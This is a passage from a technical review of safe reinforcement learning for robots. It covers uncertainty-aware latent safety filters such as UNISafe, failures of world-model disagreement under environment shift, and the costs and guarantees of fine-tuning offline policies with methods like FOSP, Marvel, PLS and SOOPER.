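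### From disagreement to a safety filter

Their method, UNISafe, is a latent safety filter, which means that it judges safety from the world model's compressed state. It starts with a Dreamer-style model trained on a log with failure labels. Five or ten smaller networks then learn to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. Each network $\hat f_k$ outputs a normal distribution, and UNISafe measures their disagreement as

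$$u(z,a) = H\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \hat f_k\Big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(\hat f_k)$$

where $z$ is the latent state, $K$ is the number of networks and $H$ is Rényi entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The subtraction removes randomness that all the networks predict. With two networks and a one-dimensional state, the score is zero if both predict the same distribution, however wide. If their means are four standard deviations apart, it is 0.68, close to the maximum of 0.69.

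The next step is to choose a threshold $\varepsilon$ above which a transition counts as unfamiliar. Seo and colleagues use conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets thresholds from held-out examples. For a robot that plays Jenga, they held out 30 trajectories and found the 90th-percentile score in each. They used the 28th smallest of these 30 values as the threshold.

UNISafe treats unfamiliar transitions as failures. Let $\ell(z)$ be a learned safety margin that is negative in a failure (the opposite sign to FISOR's danger measure), and let $\kappa$ be a positive scaling factor. The combined margin and the safety value are

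$$\tilde\ell(z,u) = \min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\varepsilon - u)\}$$

$$V(z,u) = (1-\gamma)\,\tilde\ell(z,u) + \gamma \min\Big\{\tilde\ell(z,u),\ \max_a V(z',u')\Big\}$$

where $z'$ and $u'$ are the next latent state and its uncertainty. Suppose the car's new position after the jump has a margin of 0.8, but the transition has an uncertainty of 1.5. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\kappa = 1$, the combined margin is −0.5, so the jump counts as a failure. The minimum in the second formula carries this low value back to earlier states, and a backup policy learns to steer away before the car reaches the rectangle.

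While the robot is running, UNISafe replaces a proposed action if the safety value of the predicted next state is too low. In an extended version, the robot halts if the backup action is also too uncertain. The Jenga robot kept working when the target block changed colour, but halted when the images differed greatly from its training data.

### What the conformal threshold guarantees

For a new trajectory from the same distribution as the Jenga log, there is at least a 90% chance that at least 90% of its steps score below the threshold. This limits false alarms on familiar transitions but does not guarantee that unfamiliar ones will score above the threshold.

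A random score calibrated the same way would satisfy the same guarantee but would let through about nine in ten unfamiliar transitions. A guarantee about catching unfamiliar transitions would need examples of them, and the calibration data have none. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee covers only one component of the filter, and that a prediction can be wrong even when the transition counts as familiar.

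The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 30 calibration trajectories, the share of familiar trajectories that pass averages 90%, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points.

The threshold had a large effect on error rates in the car test. Raising it by 0.3 increased the share of unsafe states classified as safe from 5% to 56%. Lowering it by 0.3 increased the share of safe states rejected from 7% to 15%.

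### UNISafe on a car, a block stack and a Jenga tower

In a second car test, the log had 1,000 expert trajectories that stayed well away from a round obstacle and 50 random ones, some of which hit it. Seo and colleagues compared UNISafe with LatentSafe, an earlier filter that ignores uncertainty. From 181 difficult starting states in which the car faced the obstacle, UNISafe kept the car safe 82% of the time and LatentSafe 63%. Over about 10,000 starting states, most of them easier, UNISafe kept it safe 97% of the time and LatentSafe 98%.

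UNISafe's advantage over LatentSafe also depended on how many random trajectories the log contained. With none, LatentSafe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe states) was 50%, no better than chance, against 84% for UNISafe. With 500, both reached 97%. In the car tests, the filter also used the car's true position, which a real robot would not have. It used this to ignore uncertainty outside the mapped area, where driving was safe but the model had little data.

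In the second task, a simulated arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. The training data consisted of 3,000 trajectories, and each filter was tested from 1,000 random starting positions.

| Method | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| CQL, which lowers the values of unlogged actions | 63% | 33% | 4% |
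| COMBO, adapted to safety | 47% | 41% | 12% |
| Filter trained only on successes | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe with ordinary ensemble variance | 54% | 18% | 28% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate of the unfiltered policy, but it overrode 38% of actions, compared with 7% for LatentSafe. Seo and colleagues describe UNISafe's failure rate as the lowest, although the version with ordinary ensemble variance failed slightly less often but left more than a quarter of attempts unfinished.

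The third task used a real Franka arm, which had to take a block from a Jenga tower and place it on top. The logged data contained 480 successful trajectories, 90 failures and 150 random movements without contact. Seo and colleagues replayed the actions from 50 attempts that had made the tower collapse. The tower collapsed in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and 82% with LatentSafe, even though they had given LatentSafe a stricter intervention threshold to make the comparison fair.

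This is strong evidence that the filter can stop dangerous actions on a real robot. However, every replay came from a failed attempt, so the test doesn't measure how often UNISafe would interrupt a good one. The blocks were also arranged roughly as in training, and the model could not filter actions reliably on a tower arranged differently.

### Rollouts that drift back to familiar states

UNISafe scores one transition at a time. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) report that disagreement becomes less useful over a long rollout. They trained Dreamer-type models on four simulated movement tasks and started 50-step rollouts from familiar and unfamiliar states. They ran the same actions in the simulator and compared the robots' positions in the two.

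In rollouts from unfamiliar states, disagreement started high but soon fell to the level seen in rollouts from familiar states, while the position error kept growing. The predicted states had drifted towards regions that were common in the training data. The model also predicted more reward than the same actions earned in the simulator. Errors in models that predict joint positions and speeds directly, without compressing images, usually make rollouts unstable, which is easier to detect.

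UNISafe partly protects against this because its safety value depends on the worst moment of a rollout, so one jump past the threshold counts as a failure even if every later state looks familiar. But it may miss a gradual drift in which no single step crosses the threshold.

Hansen and Wang report better results. They trained a model on 200 simulated tasks and tested three signals, none of which needs an ensemble:

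- how much a predicted latent state changes when the model decodes it into an image and encodes it again
- how much the prediction still changes in the later stages of generating it
- how much predictions differ when the model generates them from different random noise.

Across 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames, each signal had a rank correlation of about 0.80 in absolute value with rollout quality. But the sequences came from the training tasks, and pooling tasks of very different difficulty makes a high correlation easier to achieve. When Khan and Šiljak compared predictions within one task at the same step, the correlation between disagreement and physical error was 0.56 one step ahead and 0.22 after 15 steps.

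### When the floor becomes slippery

Khan and Šiljak also tested changes to the environment. In their simulated task, a round pusher moves a T-shaped block. The world model uses a fixed, pretrained image encoder, and they trained three networks to predict the next latent state. They ran 200 pairs of trials, and the two trials in each pair were identical until the environment changed in one of them.

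When the floor became slippery, the error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.79 times its normal level, while disagreement fell to 0.77 times its normal level. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal trials went off in only 2% of the slippery ones. Disagreement rose most, by 13%, when the lighting changed, although this had no effect on the block's movement.

In these trials the networks received the last three real images, which could have revealed the sliding. A small classifier given the same encoded images could often tell slippery sequences from normal ones. Khan and Šiljak then replaced the two earlier images with copies of the current one, which removed all signs of movement. The prediction error changed by less than 3%, so the networks had hardly used the block's motion.

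This is partly because friction never varied in the training data and the block moved only when the pusher touched it, so the current image and action were nearly enough to predict the next state. Khan and Šiljak conclude that a more varied ensemble wouldn't help if every member ignores the same information. They suggest using models that infer properties such as friction from recent movement, as some walking robots already do.

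Their test covers one task and one type of world model, and their three networks were trained for only about 5% as many steps as the published model. But the published model ignored the block's motion in the same way, so limited training doesn't explain that result.

Cao and Bansal (2026) tested UNISafe in *When World Models Lie* and found a similar problem. (This is John Cao, not the first author of *FOSP*.) They trained a car's world model on 1,500 trajectories, then added a zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. UNISafe's disagreement score was not noticeably different inside the zone, and it stayed below its threshold until the car crashed.

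### Measuring the error after each step

Cao and Bansal propose using the model's observed error instead of its disagreement. After each step, their filter compares the predicted latent state $\hat z_t$ with the state $z_t$ that the encoder infers from the new camera image:

$$e_t = \lVert z_t - \hat z_t \rVert_2$$

Recent errors set the radius of a region around the next prediction, and the filter uses the lowest safety value in that region. The radius starts at a fixed maximum because there are few past errors to use at that point. It then follows a percentile of past errors, capped at that maximum. In the simulated arm test described below, the filter starts with the 80th percentile. It raises the percentile by four points after each error above the percentile's current value and lowers it by one point after each error below. When the car entered the fast zone, its prediction error rose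 sharply and the filter steered it away from the obstacle in time.

They also tested a simulated arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When they delayed the images or changed the timing of the world model's steps, UNISafe had the lowest failure rate, but it flagged so many states as unfamiliar that the arm often stalled. Cao and Bansal's filter had the highest success rate.

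In 480 runs on a real robot arm that tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, UNISafe prevented many failures caused by a sudden jerk, an unfamiliar action. When images were delayed by ten steps, however, Cao and Bansal's filter rescued about twice as many failing attempts as the best alternative.

A filter of this kind can react only after a prediction has gone wrong. That is early enough if the car starts sliding several metres from an obstacle, but too late if the first wrong prediction comes at the collision. The comparison also depends on the encoder, because if the encoder represents an unfamiliar obstacle as a familiar scene, the predicted and inferred states may agree even though both are wrong.

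The method's theorem limits how often errors exceed the radius, but not how often the robot fails. With the settings for the simulated arm, the bound allows errors to exceed the radius on up to 47% of the steps in a 100-step episode. The theorem also assumes that new trajectories resemble the calibration data, and Cao and Bansal note that the filter's own recovery actions can break this assumption.

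### Freezing or updating the model

Even after the arm has pushed a new, heavy block a hundred times, a frozen world model like FARL's will still predict that the block moves like a light one. FOSP updates its model, so it can learn about the new block, but only from attempts in which the arm touches it.

Updating can also make the model worse. Zhao, Scannell and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Guiding World Models with Non-Curated Data*, found that simply fine-tuning a pretrained world model failed to speed up learning on many tasks. They attribute this to distribution shift between the old data and the new, which means the model may be inaccurate in the states that the new task requires. If the policy explores little, the new data are narrow, and training on them makes the model forget what it learned in pretraining. Imagined rollouts then start from the same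 narrow set of states, so the policy rarely trains on better behaviour.

Zhao and colleagues reuse the logged data in two ways during fine-tuning. They find logged trajectories that start from images similar to the new ones and keep training the model on them. They also train a policy to imitate these trajectories and let it control parts of some episodes, which keeps the robot closer to states that the model predicts well. On 72 simulated tasks with 150,000 new samples each, the total score was roughly twice that of methods that learned from scratch.

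These tasks had no safety costs, but forgetting would matter for safety too. As a policy improves, it will collide less often, so a world model trained only on the policy's recent attempts could forget what it learned from the 50 logged trajectories with contact. FOSP reduces this risk by continuing to train on the log.

The results also depend on which parts of the model are updated. Zhao and colleagues got the best results on a walking task by fine-tuning the whole model. Hansen and Wang tested this on ten unfamiliar tasks, with 50 new trajectories per task. In the table, prediction quality is measured in decibels relative to repeating the last image, so a negative number is worse than assuming that nothing moves. The task score runs from 0 to 1.

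| New data | Encoder and decoder | Predictor | Prediction quality | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Frozen | Frozen | −12.5 | 0.28 |
| Random actions | Frozen | Updated | −11.3 | Not reported |
| Random actions | Updated | Updated | +2.7 | 0.23 |
| No movement | Updated | Updated | +0.7 | 0.16 |
| Actions with uncertain outcomes | Updated | Updated | +3.0 | 0.33 |
| Human play | Updated | Updated | +3.9 | 0.36 |

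Updating only the predictor barely helped, because the frozen encoder still misrepresented the new scenes. Updating the whole model on uninformative data improved the predicted images but lowered task scores below those of the original model. Better-looking predictions therefore don't guarantee better decisions, though each score averages only three episodes per task, so small differences may be noise.

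*MEND* (2026) combines a frozen model with later updates. A detector flags suspicious predictions, which the system either corrects immediately or saves for fine-tuning. The immediate correction moves the suspicious parts of a latent state towards valid-looking ones. This could repair a distorted image, but it would do little for the car that jumps to safety, because the car's predicted position already looks valid.

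Updating the world model would also affect a filter like UNISafe, whose ensemble, threshold and safety value all depend on the model's latent states. An update that changes those states would require retraining the filter and recalibrating it on new data from the changed environment.

The most informative new data can be the most dangerous to collect. Hansen and Wang's exploration method uses their signals to choose actions with uncertain outcomes. If an arm has never touched the new kind of block, those actions may include hitting it.

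## Does fine-tuning prevent more violations than it causes?

A robot arm that meets a new kind of obstacle has to practise near it to learn to avoid it, and may hit it while practising. Cao and colleagues accept this risk because a policy that isn't fine-tuned will also meet the obstacle, and will keep hitting it if it didn't learn to avoid it from the logged data. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* is more sceptical, warning that fine-tuning after offline training is "not a loophole around safety". Once a policy starts collecting new data, it has to meet the same safety requirements as any other system that learns online.

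Suppose the unchanged policy causes a violation in a share $p_0$ of its attempts. Fine-tuning takes $n$ attempts with an average violation rate of $p_d$, and the finished policy then makes $N$ attempts with a rate of $p_1$. The comparison depends on what the robot would otherwise have done:

- If it would have kept working with the old policy, fine-tuning prevents $n(p_0 - p_d) + N(p_0 - p_1)$ violations.
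- If the $n$ attempts are extra practice before the robot starts work, fine-tuning prevents $N(p_0 - p_1) - n\,p_d$.
- If the robot would have stayed switched off, fine-tuning prevents nothing and leads to $n\,p_d + N p_1$ violations.

### The arm meets three new tasks

Cao and colleagues tested FOSP on the arm described at the start, with its log of 200 attempts. They trained the policy offline for half a million steps, then gave it three tasks that were not in the log: one with differently shaped obstacles, one with a differently shaped target and one with more obstacles. They ran 20 tests per task before, during and after fine-tuning. The ranges in brackets are 95% Wilson confidence intervals calculated from these counts.

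| Task | Success: before, during, after | Collisions before | Collisions during | Collisions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40%, 45%, 65% | 50% (30–70) | 40% (22–61) | 20% (8–42) |
| 2 | 30%, 35%, 60% | 50% (30–70) | 45% (26–66) | 30% (15–52) |
| 3 | 20%, 40%, 50% | 60% (39–78) | 40% (22–61) | 20% (8–42) |
| All | 30%, 40%, 58% | 53% (41–65) | 42% (30–54) | 23% (14–35) |

Collisions fell and successes rose on all three tasks. Overall, the collision rate dropped by 30 percentage points (interval 13 to 45), so chance is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. The evidence for each task alone is much weaker. The interval for the drop runs from about zero to 53 points on task 1 and includes a small increase on task 2.

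The fine-tuned arm still hit something in 20 to 30% of its tests. Cao and colleagues write that FOSP finishes these tasks safely and, when comparing it with SafeDreamer on the same tasks, that it can learn without violations. Their table contradicts the second claim, and it also contradicts the first unless "safely" means more safely than before.

To count the collisions that fine-tuning caused, we need to know how many attempts the robot made. The note to the table gives 40 gradient steps (updates to the networks), while the appendix gives 40 trials in one place and 40 iterations in another. The robot updates its model after each attempt, so all three could describe 40 attempts with one update each. But if each attempt led to several updates, 40 gradient steps would mean fewer than 40 attempts.

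Assume 40 attempts on task 1, with the 40% collision rate measured during fine-tuning, followed by 100 attempts at work:

| Choice | First 40 attempts | Next 100 attempts | Total collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old policy | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| Fine-tune | 16 | 20 | 36 |
| Do not deploy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the robot would have been working anyway, fine-tuning reduces collisions from the start, because even the policy in training collided less often than the old one. If the 40 attempts are extra practice, they add 16 collisions. Each later attempt prevents 0.3 collisions on average, so the robot needs 54 attempts at work to make up for its practice. The same calculation gives 90 attempts for task 2 and 40 for task 3. The combined results give 56, with a range of about 37 to 132 across the interval for the drop in collisions.

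These figures leave out failed training runs. Cao and colleagues report that their results on the real robot were unstable and sensitive to the learning rate. If finding a good setting for task 1 took three runs, with 16 collisions each, the break-even point would rise from 54 attempts to 160. The tests also had no control group, such as a second arm that practised without updating its policy.

Fine-tuning can also make a policy temporarily worse, as happened early on with FOSP in the simulated PointGoal1 task. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps and the safety cost changed steadily between measurements, FOSP accumulated about 216 units of cost over the first 100 episodes, while the old policy would have accumulated 145. FOSP would need roughly another 60 episodes at its new, lower rate to make up the difference. On the other four simulated tasks, its cost was below the starting level at every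 measurement after fine-tuning began.

### Why ordinary fine-tuning stalls

FOSP changes many things at once, which makes it hard to judge the fine-tuning step. Chen and colleagues study that step without a world model. Their method, Marvel, takes a policy and critics from an offline safe method and fine-tunes them with an ordinary online method. In their main tests, the offline method is CPQ, which raises the estimated cost of actions missing from the logged data, and the online method uses a Lagrange multiplier.

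Fine-tuning the offline policy directly worked badly. On BallCircle, a task where a ball-shaped robot moves in a circle, the offline policy had a reward of 166 and a cost of 11, below the limit of 20. After 100 fine-tuning updates, its cost was zero but its reward had fallen to 55. A policy trained from scratch had a reward of 171 after the same number of updates, but its cost was 89.

Chen and colleagues identify two causes, one of which is the cost critic. It assigns a low cost to almost every logged action and, because of offline pessimism, a high cost to unlogged ones. Online training then keeps the policy close to the logged actions, even when the true cost is far below the limit and better actions lie just outside the log.

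The other cause is the multiplier $\lambda$, which sets how heavily cost counts against reward. Offline training doesn't produce a value that suits online training. On BallCircle, one offline method ended with a multiplier of about 1,500, while online training needed about 0.65. An action that adds 0.1 to the expected cost must bring 150 more reward to be worth taking at 1,500, compared with 0.065 more at 0.65. If the multiplier instead starts at zero, the policy is trained to maximize reward with no penalty for cost until the multiplier has grown.

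### Correcting the critics before going online

Marvel corrects the critics before the robot takes any new action. It freezes the offline policy $\pi_0$, removes the pessimistic penalty and trains the critics further on the log. For cost, the update is

$$Q^c(s,a) \leftarrow c + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid s')}\big[Q^c(s',a') - \alpha_c\log\pi_0(a'\mid s')\big]$$

The reward critic has a matching update. The logarithm is an entropy term, which raises both estimates where the policy's choice of action is more random. Chen and colleagues recommend giving this term a larger weight for reward, to encourage exploration, and a smaller one for cost, to keep the cost estimate accurate.

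One check of the critics compared their rankings of state-action pairs with rankings from simulated episodes. A rank correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative correlation means that the critic tends to rank the pairs backwards. For logged pairs on BallCircle, the correction raised the correlation from −0.39 to 0.83 for reward and from 0.17 to 0.83 for cost. On CarRun, a driving task, it raised the cost correlation for logged pairs from −0.43 to 0.49. For random pairs on CarRun, the cost correlation reached only 0.13, so the correction helps least on pairs that the log may not cover, where exploration is most dangerous.

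Chen and colleagues also bound the error that remains after $K$ rounds of this training:

$$\lVert Q^c_K - Q^c_{\pi_0}\rVert \le \frac{\sqrt{C\,\tilde\epsilon_c}}{1-\gamma} + \gamma^K\,\lVert Q^c_0 - Q^c_{\pi_0}\rVert$$

Here $Q^c_{\pi_0}$ is the exact solution for the frozen policy, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the root-mean-square error over the states and actions that the policy visits. The coefficient $C$ measures how well the log covers those states and actions, and $\tilde\epsilon_c$ is the error from limited data and imperfect networks, which grows with the entropy weight. The second term is what remains of the original critic's error. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an initial error of 10 shrinks to less than 0.1 after 500 rounds. The first term doesn't shrink with more rounds. If $C\tilde\epsilon_c = 0.0004$, the first term equals 2, which is a tenth of the cost limit.

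The bound requires $C$ to be finite, so it does not cover a policy that takes actions the behaviour policy never took. It also applies only to the frozen policy, so it does not limit violations in the new states the policy visits once fine-tuning changes it. In practice, the corrected critics were too optimistic about actions missing from the log. Chen and colleagues consider this optimism useful because it encourages exploration, but it also makes early violations more likely.

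### Controlling the multiplier

Marvel limits those violations by adjusting the multiplier with feedback control, much as a thermostat adjusts heating:

$$\lambda = \max\big(I + k_1 E + k_2 F,\ 0\big)$$

Here $E$ is the smoothed amount by which recent cost exceeds the limit, $I$ accumulates past excesses, and $F$ is the recent rise in cost. This is a PID controller, named for its proportional, integral and derivative terms. Marvel also adapts the three gains. It strengthens the response to excess cost when the average cost is above the limit and weakens it when the average is below. It also increases $k_2$ when costs fluctuate.

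Suppose the limit is 20 and the cost has just risen from 30 to 60. With $k_1 = k_2 = 0.01$, the excess of 40 and the rise of 30 immediately set the multiplier to at least 0.7. An ordinary update that starts from zero and adds 0.001 times the excess would raise the multiplier by 0.04 each time, so it would need 18 updates to reach 0.7. Each update in Marvel's experiments uses three new episodes, so the delay would be 54 episodes.

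Without the corrected critics, training stalled much as before, and without the feedback controller, costs took much longer to fall. On BallCircle, correcting only the cost critic gave a final reward of 64, compared with 604 for the full method.

### What Marvel did to the cost

This table shows Marvel's reward and cost on six simulated tasks, averaged over five training runs. The cost limit is 20 on every task.

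| Task | Before: reward / cost | After 20% of fine-tuning | After all fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle | 166 / 11.0 | 580 / 19.2 | 604 / 19.8 |
| BallRun | 262 / 3.0 | 276 / 5.8 | 307 / 5.5 |
| CarCircle | 265 / 14.0 | 331 / 18.8 | 341 / 19.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 113 / 17.0 | 1,344 / 19.2 | 1,545 / 20.0 |
| CarRun | 544 / 72.0 | 538 / 17.0 | 548 / 18.2 |
| AntCircle | 4.0 / 39.0 | 4.0 / 0.0 | 5.6 / 0.9 |

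Marvel kept the average cost within the limit on all six tasks and increased the reward, often by a lot. But on the first four tasks, the offline policy was already within the limit, and fine-tuning raised its cost. The fine-tuned BallCircle policy incurs 8.8 more units of cost per episode than the offline policy, so no number of later episodes will make up for violations during training. On CarRun, fine-tuning lowers the cost by about 54 units per episode.

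Marvel is working as intended, since it maximises reward while allowing any cost below a set limit. An operator whose policy is already safe enough may accept a higher cost within that limit for more reward, but one who wants fewer collisions needs to lower the limit or fine-tune only when the old policy's cost exceeds it.

The costs during fine-tuning matter too. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Marvel can cause an initial spike in cost, although on BallCircle and CarCircle it came close to its best performance within 20 updates, or about 60 episodes. When they started from a different offline method on CarRun, the cost rose from 17 to 60 after a fifth of the training and ended at 19.2, while reward nearly doubled. They also plot the best reward reached against the total cost incurred so far. Marvel does better on this plot than the other training methods, but they don't compare it with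 leaving the policy unchanged.

Policy expansion, the frozen-policy technique that FOSP adapts, was one of those other methods. In Chen and colleagues' tests, it finished over the cost limit on four of the six tasks, even with Marvel's controller for the multiplier. The result doesn't apply directly to FOSP, which uses a world model and includes cost when it chooses between the two policies. But it does show that a frozen policy gives little protection if the critics that choose between the two policies are wrong.

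Li, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, report that fine-tuning choices that work well in one setting can fail completely in another. They recommend preserving whichever is stronger, the pretrained policy or the logged data. The results strongly agreed with their predictions in 45 of 63 cases and contradicted them in three. Their study concerns performance rather than safety.

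### How much practice can a starting policy save?

A better starting policy should reduce the number of real attempts, but there is a limit to how much it can help. Xie, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Finetuning*, study environments with $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps. The learner may run a given starting policy, explore on its own, or combine the two. They prove that, in the worst case, any method needs at least on the order of

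$$\frac{H^3 S\,\min\{C^*, A\}}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward. The coefficient $C^*$ measures how well the starting policy covers the best one, as in the earlier theory of offline learning. Ignoring constants and logarithms, learning from scratch takes $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. With ten actions and $C^* = 2$, a starting policy can therefore cut the number of episodes to about a fifth. If $C^*$ is 10 or more, it saves nothing in the worst case.

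The proof uses many separate choices between $A$ actions. The starting policy picks at random among the first $K = \min\{C^*, A\}$ actions, which shows that the best action is one of them. The learner can ignore the other actions but still has to try each of the $K$ often enough to tell which is best. When $C^*$ is smaller than $A$, the learner can achieve the bound by running the starting policy repeatedly, recording what happens and learning offline from that record, and more sophisticated exploration cannot improve on this method in the worst case.

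Fine-tuning can take fewer episodes than learning from scratch when the starting policy is good only for the first part of a task. Suppose an arm's attempt has 80 steps and the starting policy covers the best policy well for the first 76, with a coefficient of 2. The learner can use the starting policy to reach step 76 and explore only the last four steps. With ten actions, the bound that Xie and colleagues prove for this hybrid is about a fifth of the number of episodes needed from scratch, again ignoring constants and logarithms. An arm that already moves well but has a new obstacle near its target is in a similar situation.

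These results concern reward, not safety, and they count episodes, each of which may contain many violations or none. They also assume a finite number of states, so they don't provide an episode count for a robot that learns from camera images. They matter here because they show that a starting policy cannot always make $n$ small. When $n$ is large, the violation rate during those $n$ attempts matters more.

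### Adjusting two numbers instead of a network

Wachi and colleagues reduce the risk of each attempt by changing very little. Their method, Provably Lifetime Safe RL (PLS), leaves the offline-trained network fixed and adjusts only the pair of numbers it takes as a request, a total reward $R$ and a total cost $G$:

1. Start with a pair that is known to keep the average cost below the limit $b$.
2. Run the policy with that pair for 20 episodes and record the average reward and cost.
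3. Fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the result of each untried pair and the uncertainty of that prediction.
4. Treat a pair as safe only if a cautious upper estimate of its cost is below $b$.
5. Test the safe pairs that would teach the most about other pairs. Once there is little left to learn, choose safe pairs that may earn the highest reward.

The upper estimate is the predicted cost plus $\alpha$ standard deviations, where

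$$\alpha = \sqrt{2\log\frac{|Z|\,j^2\pi^2}{6\Delta}}$$

Here $|Z|$ is the number of candidate pairs, $j$ counts the evaluations so far, $\pi$ is the constant 3.14, and $\Delta$ is the accepted probability of failure. With 100 candidates, ten evaluations and $\Delta = 0.05$, $\alpha$ is about 5. If the limit is 20 and the predicted cost is 14, the method accepts the pair when the standard deviation is 1 and rejects it when it is 1.5.

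Wachi and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1 - \Delta$, every pair the method tries during adjustment has an expected cost within the limit. This guarantee limits only the average cost, so it still allows violations.

The guarantee also requires a safe starting pair and a cost that does not change too sharply between neighbouring pairs. To justify the Gaussian process, Wachi and colleagues assume that the environment is nearly deterministic, that the log contains returns like the requested ones, and that the network can represent the right policy. A small requested cost is a sensible starting point, but some policies incur far more cost than requested, so someone may have to test the first pair in the real environment to know that it is safe.

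In theory, the method should account for the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which cost can change between pairs, but their experiments set it to zero. Taken literally, the formula would then classify every pair as safe as soon as one is, so the program presumably checks each pair's own upper estimate instead. Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that a few unsafe deployments can occur because accurate Gaussian processes are not always possible.

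On nine simulated tasks with a cost limit of 20, PLS was the only one of seven methods whose average cost stayed within the limit on every task. The same kind of network exceeded the limit on two tasks when $G$ was set to the limit and $R$ to the highest reward in the log. On one of those two, in which a four-legged robot moves in a circle, PLS reduced the cost from 2.23 times the limit to 0.77 times, while the reward fell only from 0.47 to 0.41. On four of the nine tasks, PLS raised the cost but kept it below the limit, much as Marvel did.

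PLS can make a policy more or less cautious, but it can't teach the policy anything new. If the network doesn't recognise a new kind of obstacle, requesting a lower cost may not help the arm avoid it.

### Must some practice attempts fail?

*Escaping Offline Pessimism* (2026) proposes a different way to obtain new experience. Researchers train a policy offline both to do its main task and to collect data near the edge of what the log covers. They can test its behaviour before using it, and it doesn't change while it collects data, so a bad update can't make it dangerous during collection. They can then train offline on the new data. The policy still has to enter less familiar situations, which may lead to violations.

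Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, go further and prove that a learner can stay within its cost limit in every training episode. Their method, SOOPER, combines a world model with a cautious policy that is already safe, called the prior. Before each action, it checks whether

$$\sum_{i<t}\gamma^i c_i + \gamma^t\,\bar Q^c(s_t,a_t) < d$$

The sum is the cost so far in the episode. $\bar Q^c$ is a deliberately high estimate of the further cost if the robot takes the proposed action and then follows the prior, with a penalty wherever the world model is uncertain. If the total reaches the limit $d$, the prior acts instead. With a limit of 5 and a cost so far of 3, the robot can take an action with a discounted estimate of 1.5 but not one with an estimate of 2.5.

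The new policy explores freely inside the world model, where a rollout ends as soon as the prior would have to take over. The policy then receives only a cautious estimate of the reward the prior would earn, so it learns to avoid takeovers when it can safely earn more reward itself. In benchmark tests that started from offline or simulated training, SOOPER was safer and earned more reward than the other methods. Wendl and colleagues also used it for learning on real hardware.

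With high probability, the expected cost stays within $d$ in every training episode, so fine-tuning can learn without breaking the limit. The theorem has two demanding conditions. First, the model's uncertainty estimates must contain the true next state everywhere, apart from random noise. The slippery-floor test described earlier showed that a change in the environment can break this condition without raising the ensemble's disagreement. Second, the prior must keep its cost within the limit in every environment that the model's uncertainty estimates allow.

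If the limit allowed few collisions, FOSP's offline policy would not qualify as a safe prior on the new tasks, because it hit something in about half of its tests. A recovery policy might be a better choice. Li and colleagues found that FARL's check, which hands control to such a policy, reduced failures by 73% during fine-tuning on a real robot arm. But SOOPER's guarantee would hold only if the recovery policy were already safe around the new obstacle.
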